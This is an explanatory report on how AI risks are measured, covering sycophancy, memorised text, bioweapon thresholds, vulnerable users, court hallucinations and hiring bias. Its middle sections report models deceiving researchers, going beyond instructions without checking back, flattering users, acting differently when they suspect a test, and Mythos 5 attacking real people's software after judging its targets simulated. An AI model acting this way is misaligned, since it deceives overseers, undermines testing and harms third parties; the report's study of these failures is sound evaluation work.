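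Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because thumbs-up ratings were among its measures of success and had also been part of the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

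The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI didn't say how many people had used the flattering version of GPT‑4o. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but the update was live for less than a week, so it probably reached fewer. The user total also doesn't show how many people the update harmed.

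ChatGPT's sycophancy was mainly a model-level risk. The same shift in behavior affected someone who wanted praise for a poem and someone who wanted encouragement to quit a job that afternoon. The system around the model also contributed, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The evidence comes from many uses of one application, so it doesn't show how the model would have behaved in another company's product with different instructions.

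### Memorised text

Models can also store passages from their training data and repeat them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from four models that companies offer to the public. They cite earlier research which found that some open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised books so thoroughly that long parts were easy to extract.

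Companies that face copyright claims argue that training on books is fair use because it turns the books into something new. This argument doesn't settle whether a product can lawfully reproduce a chapter in its output.

The results for books don't show how often models repeat personal data. A popular novel may appear in the training data many times, in whole or in part, while a private person's address may appear once, so the address is probably harder to memorise. A model may be more likely to confabulate such rare facts. A correct address breaches the person's privacy, while an invented one could send a stranger to somebody else's home. A tester has to check whether the address is correct before classifying the output as a privacy breach or a confabulation.

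A failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. If a model repeats a particular passage in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries once will almost certainly miss it. With 100 attempts the chance of finding it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A popular chatbot may get far more requests than that. Extraction tests therefore give a minimum estimate of what a model has memorised, and a better method can raise that estimate without any change to the model.

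Deployers can block some of this output. A filter that looks for exact copies may stop a page of a novel but let through an address with "Street" shortened to "St". Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

### Setting a threshold for biological weapons

A developer can withdraw a model after learning from users that it flatters them. But the developer can't wait for users to reveal that a model helps people make biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. It therefore has to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release without extra protection.

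To set such a threshold, the developer first describes a person it is worried about, such as a novice with a laboratory and an internet connection. It then decides how much more that person would have to achieve with the model than without it, and chooses substitute tests because the real task would be unethical to run. Finally, it decides what to do if the model passes the tests or the results are inconclusive. The developer can do all of this without knowing which products people will build.

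Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests for these thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold among the changes since the previous report. A claim that a model is below a threshold therefore means little without the threshold's date and wording.

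The best way to measure how much a model helps is to give it to some people and not to others. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The participants had very little experience, with the two groups averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale covering skills such as pipetting and cell culture. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

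*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result. Participants did the tasks on a computer, and the comparison group could use the internet. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with a model and 0.17 without. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which the two groups did about equally well.

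The simplest explanation for the difference is that a model can supply knowledge more easily than practical skill. A novice who knows the right procedure can still contaminate a sample. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the practical steps are the main obstacle, at least for novices with mid-2025 models.

The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If help raised the share of novices who completed a task from 50% to 65%, a trial of this size would fail to find a statistically significant improvement about half the time. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and a trained biologist might benefit more from a model than a novice would. Neither study measured how many people would want to misuse a model, which a developer would need to know to estimate the risk from a measured ability.

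### Withholding a model before anyone uses it

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, a decision it based on model-level evidence alone. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what someone had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

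*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model didn't follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help, the kind of work where such behaviour can do the most damage.

A deployer could have dealt with part of this problem by denying the model access to email, so that it couldn't send messages nobody asked for. But deception is difficult to handle in an application because the deployer often relies on the model's own account of what it has done. Each company that built an agent on GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to find its own way to check that account, so it made sense for OpenAI to act once, before release.

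The decision also suggests that OpenAI had changed its practice. After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it had mostly used tests of deception and hallucination to track progress and had seldom blocked a release because of them. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. An unreleased model could still harm OpenAI staff who use it at work.

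No customer had used the model, so OpenAI was responding to a hazard rather than an incident. Its tests could show that the behaviour occurred under certain conditions, but not how often it would have happened in customers' products or how much it would have harmed those customers.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it seems to be in a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

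Anthropic uses a narrower measure, looking for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a choice it makes. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests and measure different things, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

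How much this matters depends on how the suspicion changes behaviour. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test scenarios. If all of them count as evidence, a standard rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on its rate of bad behaviour, with 95% confidence. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of them and behaves well only for that reason. The other 40 scenarios support a limit of only about 7.5%. This is the worst case, and the right limit could lie anywhere between the two. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August report does list as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

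A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

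Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

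## Risks that appear only in a particular use

A good answer can still do harm if someone uses it for the wrong purpose, if the wrong person follows it, or if it ends up where nobody checks it. In an assault case in England and Wales, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, the officer wanted the "most tear-jerking" version to get the highest sentence. The same text would have harmed nobody if a screenwriter had asked for it. The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence, but the judges said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

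A test of Copilot's writing would have missed the problem, because the statement could have been well written and still unacceptable in court. A better test judges the same output again after changing the purpose, the user or the setting. Moving a model from a recipe app to a crisis chat changes both its users and its answers, which makes it harder to see how much the users matter.

### The same advice for different people

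Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, ran this kind of test on advice about health and money. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn the requests for advice into questions without personal details. They kept six questions on each of eight themes, including debt, buying a home, dieting and substance use, and put all 48 to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models at the time.

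People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. The researchers chose three clients at each level for every theme, 72 in all, and described each with 14 facts such as age, income, health and family situation.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer once for a generic user and again for particular clients whose profiles it was given. Each overall score, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), reflected how likely the advice was to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how good the answer's safeguards were. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

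| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

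For highly vulnerable clients, the scores fell from about 5 to about 3, although the answers were the same.

One of these clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model suggested eating a bit less, stepping on the scales once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, and the judge gave it a 5. For someone recovering from anorexia, weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse. The answer tells people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only after all the instructions.

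Another example is less convincing. A father of two earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The first step in the model's advice is to put all of it in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging, because the debt costs more than 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. But the next step is to pay off high-interest debt. Waiting a month would cost him about $47, and he would lose much more only if he stopped at the first step. They also worry that terms such as "CD ladders" would discourage him from acting at all, which is plausible, but they didn't test it on anyone.

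Part of the two-point fall may come from the judge's instructions. They allowed the judge to score an answer one point lower than the usual rules suggested if the client was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the client was not very vulnerable. If the judge always used this allowance, it would explain about half of the fall for highly vulnerable clients and all of the rise for the least vulnerable. But it can't explain why health scores for clients of medium vulnerability fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the instructions contained no such allowance for them.

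Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's scores against ratings by human experts, and they call this a fundamental limitation. They take some reassurance from finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects. But the same judge scored every combination with the same instructions, so a bias in the judge would also produce a consistent pattern. The study is good evidence that a safety score can depend on who the user is, but weaker evidence of how much. The researchers also selected questions whose safest answer depends on the person asking, so the average gap across everything people ask a chatbot is probably smaller.

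### What users tell a chatbot about themselves

In the first study, the models received no information about the clients. Real users often mention their circumstances, which might lead to safer advice. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For a question about whether to pay off debt or invest, for example, the first fact was the client's income.

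The researchers added the facts in two orders. Ten professionals per theme ranked the 14 facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice of order made no significant difference to the results. The overlap suggests that people would mention most of what an adviser needs to know, but it relies on what they say they would do. People may be more or less open about a drinking problem in a survey than when they type a quick question. The professionals also disagreed with each other about substance use, where their agreement was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for debt.

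When the question included five facts, the judge's scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to nearly 4. Kempermann and colleagues describe the effect of disclosure as minimal, but their figures show a larger change for finance, where the gap between scores with and without a profile fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health, the gap fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini.

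These gaps are hard to interpret. The judge apparently had the added facts from the question even when it had no profile, so a gap could shrink because the scoring became stricter rather than because the advice improved. The figures also seem to count differences in both directions. The least vulnerable clients still had a finance gap of 0.7 to 0.8 with five added facts, although the judge rated the advice safer for them than for a generic user. So some of the remaining gap for vulnerable clients may be ordinary variation in the judge's scores.

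A deployer can ask users for such facts. A dieting app, for example, could ask for a user's age and any history of eating disorders before it suggests weighing anything. A general chatbot can't ask every user about every possible vulnerability, and many people would find the questions intrusive.

### Scripted prompts and real users

Kempermann and colleagues used invented clients, but NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme also tested applications with real people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's dietary needs or plan a trip.

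The pilot had three levels of testing. In model testing, testers sent a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for something they might want, such as a meal that suited their own diet. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. Annotators rated the conversations, and 51 red teamers and 19 field testers answered questionnaires.

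NIST published scores for three of the applications. The last column of the table below is calculated from those scores and leaves out anything that NIST measured only in field testing.

| Application | Model testing | Field testing, as published | Field testing, same questions as model testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

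The published model-testing and field scores measure different things, so although the TV guide scored as riskier in the field and the meal planner as much safer, real use may not have caused those changes. An engineer usually ran the fixed prompts, so the model-testing scores come from annotators alone, while the field scores average the annotators' ratings with the users'. The annotators also answered two extra questions about the field conversations, including one about superfluous information, on which all three applications did badly.

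Only five questions count towards the scores at both levels, and on those five the TV guide's gap shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59. Most of its extra risk in field testing came from users who found it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. They gave it zero, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. Someone who saw only the published score of 4.29 might wrongly conclude that the guide revealed spoilers in real use.

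The meal planner's gap hardly changes, so the different questions don't explain it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model performs badly on automated single prompts, or the prompts don't reflect how people plan meals. The first explanation can't be the main reason, because annotators who read the field conversations also gave them low risk scores.

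The prompts make the other two explanations more likely. According to NIST (2025), all eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them as raw as possible. Several began with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense unless the application has received an earlier message.

The field score is not necessarily the right one. About one person in a hundred has coeliac disease, so there is about an 83% chance that a random group of 19 testers would include nobody with it. One of the fixed prompts, however, asked for a meal for a coeliac patient. Scripts are better than field tests at finding rare problems that somebody has already thought of, but worse at showing what ordinary users run into.

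Greenberg and colleagues say that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples, and that NIST hadn't yet worked out how uncertain the scores were. The difference between 2.29 and 2.88 could therefore be due to chance. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. The overall risk score is the worst of the three levels, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from those eight prompts.

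NIST also used the tasks as substitutes for more serious ones. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and meal planning represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. This let NIST test without exposing anyone to real secrets, but an application that withholds spoilers won't necessarily protect a patient's private information.

On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in this style. Its users can interpret differences between the scores more easily if they ask the same core questions at every level.

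### Invented citations in court

When a model invents facts, the damage can be much greater in some settings, such as courts. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a website that analysed the data.

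The total counts only cases that courts have noticed and written about. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. Nobody can turn the total into an error rate without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI.

Counts of British court cases affected by AI differ because they include different kinds of cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October by including both suspected and confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. Its total includes other problems with AI tools, such as one involving a tear-jerking victim statement. In another of the 25, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that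 an AI had invented.

Testing a model on its own can show how often it invents a legal case, but not whether anyone will check. If a model invents 2% of its citations and a legal brief contains ten, about 18% of such briefs would include at least one fake. A lawyer who looks up every case would keep all the fakes from reaching the judge, while one who is in a hurry and looks up nothing would let them all through.

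A test with lawyers would also miss the largest group of users. Most decisions in the database involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they may not know that a citation can be fake or where to look it up. Their baseline is also different, because without AI a lawyer would have searched a legal database, while they might have filed an argument that cited no cases.

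Products for lawyers need their own tests. Many search a legal database and pass the results to the model, which should reduce hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Automatic checks against court records can catch a case that doesn't exist. As Hicks points out, AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. These are harder to catch because every case they cite may be real.

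### Invented sentences in medical notes

Some clinics use speech recognition to turn a consultation into written notes. During a pause or a noise, these models sometimes confabulate, writing a fluent sentence that nobody said. This is a nuisance in the subtitles of a podcast, but in a patient's notes, an invented "She is allergic to penicillin" could lead doctors to avoid the best antibiotic for years.

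The standard test of a speech model counts the wrong, missing and added words and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of a 1,500-word consultation includes five added words that invent an allergy, they raise the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, the same as five stray "ums" would.

Test recordings can also differ from speech in a clinic. A model may do well on people reading aloud at a steady pace but badly on a patient who stops to search for words after a stroke. If few of the test recordings had long pauses, these errors would barely affect the average score. A tester could compare the model's notes with recordings of real consultations, made with the patients' consent, and count invented sentences separately for patients who pause often.

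The tester would also have to look at how the doctor reviews the notes. A doctor who reads each note straight after the appointment will probably spot an allergy that nobody mentioned, but one who approves twenty notes at the end of the day may not. If the application has deleted the recording, the only way to check later is to ask the patient, who may never see the notes.

### Chatbots inside children's toys

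A language model inside a teddy bear might give the same answers as it would on a website. If a user asked how to light a match, it could explain that you strike the match away from your body and hold it level. That answer helps an adult on a camping trip but endangers a four-year-old alone in a bedroom. It would still pass a test that checked only whether it was correct.

Text warnings don't help a child who can't read, and if a toy has no screen, a parent in the next room can't glance at the conversation. The speech recogniser may also mishear a small child, so that the model answers a question the child didn't ask. Testing the model with clear, typed sentences would not reveal this problem.

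Long use also raises the chance of an unsuitable reply. Suppose one reply in 5,000 is unsuitable for a child, and a child has 100 exchanges a day with the toy. The chance of at least one unsuitable reply is about 45% over a month, but only 4% in a test of 200 single questions. The true risk could be higher if the toy's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, which testing with single questions can't show.

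A toy maker has an advantage over the developer of a general chatbot because it knows that the user is probably a small child and can include this in the model's instructions for every conversation. The highly vulnerable clients in *Safe for Whom?* were at risk partly because the models didn't know who was asking. A toy maker can also block whole topics, such as matches, without annoying many legitimate users. Adults can test these measures using transcripts of how children talk, so that no child has to hear the failures.

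### Describing a use case before testing it

Testers often start with the tests they already have, but *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a guide to planning evaluations, has them set objectives, success criteria and constraints before they choose a method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, also starts with what an organisation wants to find out and builds a set of tests around it.

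A short written description of the use case is enough to start. The steps below use the example of a chatbot that helps tenants respond to an eviction notice.

1. Write down what people will do with the output. A tenant will probably copy it into a court form.
2. Describe the users and anyone else the output could affect, including those with the most to lose. Some tenants will read little English, and some will have children living with them.
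3. List what the application will know about each user and what users may leave out. A tenant might not mention that a deadline has already passed.
4. Follow the output until it takes effect. Note who could catch a mistake before then and whether anyone could undo it afterwards.
5. Note which configuration people will use, so that the tests can match it, and how long a typical conversation lasts.
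6. Before seeing any results, decide which failures count, how many are acceptable and what users would do without the application. A tenant with no lawyer might otherwise not respond at all.

The description helps the tester decide which tests to run. The tester can check dates and legal rules with scripted prompts, which can cover a kind of tenancy that the chatbot gets wrong but a few volunteers may never ask about. The tester has to watch real people use the chatbot to find out whether tenants mention a missed deadline, because the writer of a script decides in advance what the tenant will say.

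## Deciding who is harmed: one person, a group or society

If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice, it harms that tenant. If it makes the mistake more often for people who write broken English, it also harms them as a group. And if so many tenants lose their homes this way that people stop expecting a fair hearing, it harms society, including people who have never used the chatbot. One fault can cause all three kinds of harm, so a classifier should test for each separately.

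### A test for each kind of harm

A harm is individual if someone with access to all the records could identify a victim and explain how the AI system left them worse off than the baseline. The victim doesn't have to know about the harm. For example, a patient may never find out about an invented allergy in their notes, but anyone who compared the notes with a recording of the appointment could tell whose notes were wrong.

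A group harm falls on people because of a trait they share, such as sex, race, age or language. The test is whether the rate of harm changes when the trait changes and everything else stays the same. A large number of victims isn't enough. If a recipe app's bad advice gives food poisoning to 1,000 people who are a cross-section of its users, it has caused 1,000 individual harms. If the app gives that advice only in Welsh, it has also harmed Welsh speakers as a group. Often the trait only makes harm more likely, so the harm may show up in statistics even though nobody can tell which members of the group it affected.

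A societal harm damages something people share, such as fair elections, reliable courts or a clean river. One test is to imagine that everyone the system directly affected has been fully compensated, and ask whether anything is still damaged. A lawyer who files a brief with invented citations can repay the other side's costs, but judges would still have to check citations they could once trust, which slows the courts for everybody.

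### Why individual harms don't always add up to a societal one

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to each other. Smuha's main example is a biased facial recognition system that leads to discrimination against people of colour. Each person it affects suffers an individual harm, and together these make a collective harm. The system also causes a societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The sum of the individual harms does not include this societal harm.

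The sum of individual harms can be close to zero when the societal harm is large. Suppose a campaign uses a language model to send each voter a tailored, misleading message, and this changes enough votes to decide a close election. Few recipients would notice any loss, and those whose candidate won might be pleased, but the result would also bind people who never received a message. The opposite can happen too. 10,000 cases of food poisoning add up to a lot of individual harm, but if hospitals can cope, they may not damage anything that people share.

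Someone could object that a society consists of people, so a complete enough sum of individual harms would include the societal harm. A sum that covered every resident's interest in equal treatment might come close, though Smuha holds that the societal interest goes beyond any such sum. People classifying harms don't need to settle this, because on either view, counting only the people directly affected understates the harm.

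Smuha describes three reasons why nobody may bring a claim even when individuals have suffered some harm:

- People may not know that an AI system affected them, or may be unable to prove it. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem.
- The loss to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, which is the threshold problem.
- People may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, which is the egocentrism problem. Someone who gives personal data to a free quiz app may also help a campaign to target friends who agreed to nothing.

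Smuha counts a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it is wrongful. A translator who loses a contract to a better translator suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged them. Whether a harm has to be wrongful affects how to classify differences between groups, for example in hiring.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models. The researchers took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in all. Each pair shared the same education, work history, age and gender, but one applicant had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Acting as a hiring manager,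 each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers tested for gender discrimination in the same way, using 48,048 pairs.

The table shows the five models for which they describe both gaps in detail. A positive figure means the model favoured White or male applicants, and a negative one means it favoured Black or female applicants.

| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
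| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured White applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear gap. The largest of the nine gaps was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and two were small enough that chance could explain them, given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues think developers' post-training probably caused the reversal, but they didn't test this.

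GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, advancing only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. If race had made no difference, each count would have been about 700, give or take 40. The gap of 510 is 2.12% of all the pairs tested.

In the experiment, anyone can look up the 953 Black applicants who lost out to an identical rival, but a real applicant has no identical rival to be compared with. If an employer used this model on 10,000 Black applicants, about 212 fewer would get an interview than if they had all had White names, but nobody could say which ones, so this group harm shows only in statistics.

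The gap between groups also doesn't capture some individual harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the White one, so most cancelled out in the gap between groups. A model could have no racial gap and still reject many people who would have got an interview under another name.

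The size and direction of a gap depend on what the researchers ask the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked the models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. The models' average salary estimates were higher for the male versions in every case, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were $899 higher for men.

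This is consistent with the finding that no model released since 2024 clearly favoured men for interviews, because a model might invite more women and still suggest paying them less. The male and female versions also differed in more than the name. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", as people often describe them. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, the name, title and pronouns alone still made a detectable difference in about half of the cases, and in those cases they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

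Keita and colleagues also cite an audit by An and colleagues (2025), in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Comparing all women with all men would miss the harm to Black men, so a classifier should look at combinations of traits when there is enough data. In another study they cite (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), adding realistic details about the employer and the job produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

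The risk of biased screening of job applicants lies partly in the model, since different models gave different results with the same prompt, and partly in its use, since the task and the prompt also affect the results. An employer can't rely on a published audit of a model and has to test the whole screening process with its own instructions. The harm is mainly to groups, but it also becomes societal if biased screening is so common that job seekers can no longer expect equal treatment.

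### When a disparity is a harm, and compared with what

Gao and colleagues compare the models with equal treatment, which any gap violates, and with human recruiters. For the recruiters, they cite a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White applicants after adjusting for employer and occupation. That figure comes from an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about half a point wider than the recruiters' gap. But Keita and colleagues give the gap in the same experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the recruiters.

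GPT-5.4-mini has no clear racial gap, so it harms neither group by the standard of equal treatment. If it replaced human recruiters, White applicants would lose an advantage and be worse off than before, but most people wouldn't call that wrongful, and it isn't a harm on Smuha's definition. Llama-3.1-8B would remove the advantage and also put White applicants about three points behind, which is a harm even by the standard of equal treatment.

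A gap between two groups also doesn't show whether either is better or worse off than before. In the invented example below, an employer can keep its human recruiters or use one of two screening tools.

| Share who get an interview (invented figures) | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human recruiters | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Tool A | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
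| Tool B | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

Tool A has the largest gap between the groups, but it gives everyone a better chance of an interview than the recruiters do. Tool B treats the groups equally but gives everyone a worse chance than the recruiters do. If the tools are compared with the recruiters, tool B harms both groups and tool A harms neither. If they are compared with equal treatment, only tool A causes harm, and it harms Black applicants.

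The better baseline depends on the number of jobs, which more interviews don't increase. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply and the employer chooses fairly among those it interviews. Black applicants would get 44% of the jobs with the recruiters, 43% with tool A and 50% with tool B. So they would do slightly worse with tool A than with the recruiters after all. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs, flats or university places, one group can gain only if another loses, so equal treatment is usually the right comparison.

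The counselling chatbot that works badly in Welsh is different, because helping English speakers well takes nothing away from Welsh speakers. NIST's comparison with no AI system makes more sense here, but it can mislead if the chatbot has replaced a Welsh-speaking counsellor, who then has to be the baseline. Even if the chatbot has replaced nobody, a public health service may owe both groups the same quality of care, and by that different standard the disparity is a harm.

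American regulators often use a ratio instead of a gap. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is a warning sign of discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests using this rule to compare a hiring model's results across groups before an employer publishes a job advertisement. The recruiters in the example just pass, because 8% is four fifths of 10%, and tool A fails, with a ratio of 75%. If the recruiters had interviewed 50% of White and 48% of Black applicants, the gap would still be two points but the ratio would be 96%. A report of a disparity should therefore give the rate for each group, so readers can apply whichever baseline they think is right.

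### Many employers relying on one model

Suppose each of ten employers rejects an applicant with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If they all follow the same model's decision, the chance is 30%.

In both cases each employer rejects 30% of applicants, and an applicant can expect three rejections on average. Someone who audited the employers one at a time would see no difference between the cases. The risk is at the ecosystem level, but the harm falls on individuals who can't get an interview anywhere. If the model also rejects people with a certain trait more often, the same arrangement harms them as a group, and they can't escape it by applying to another employer.

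Using different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

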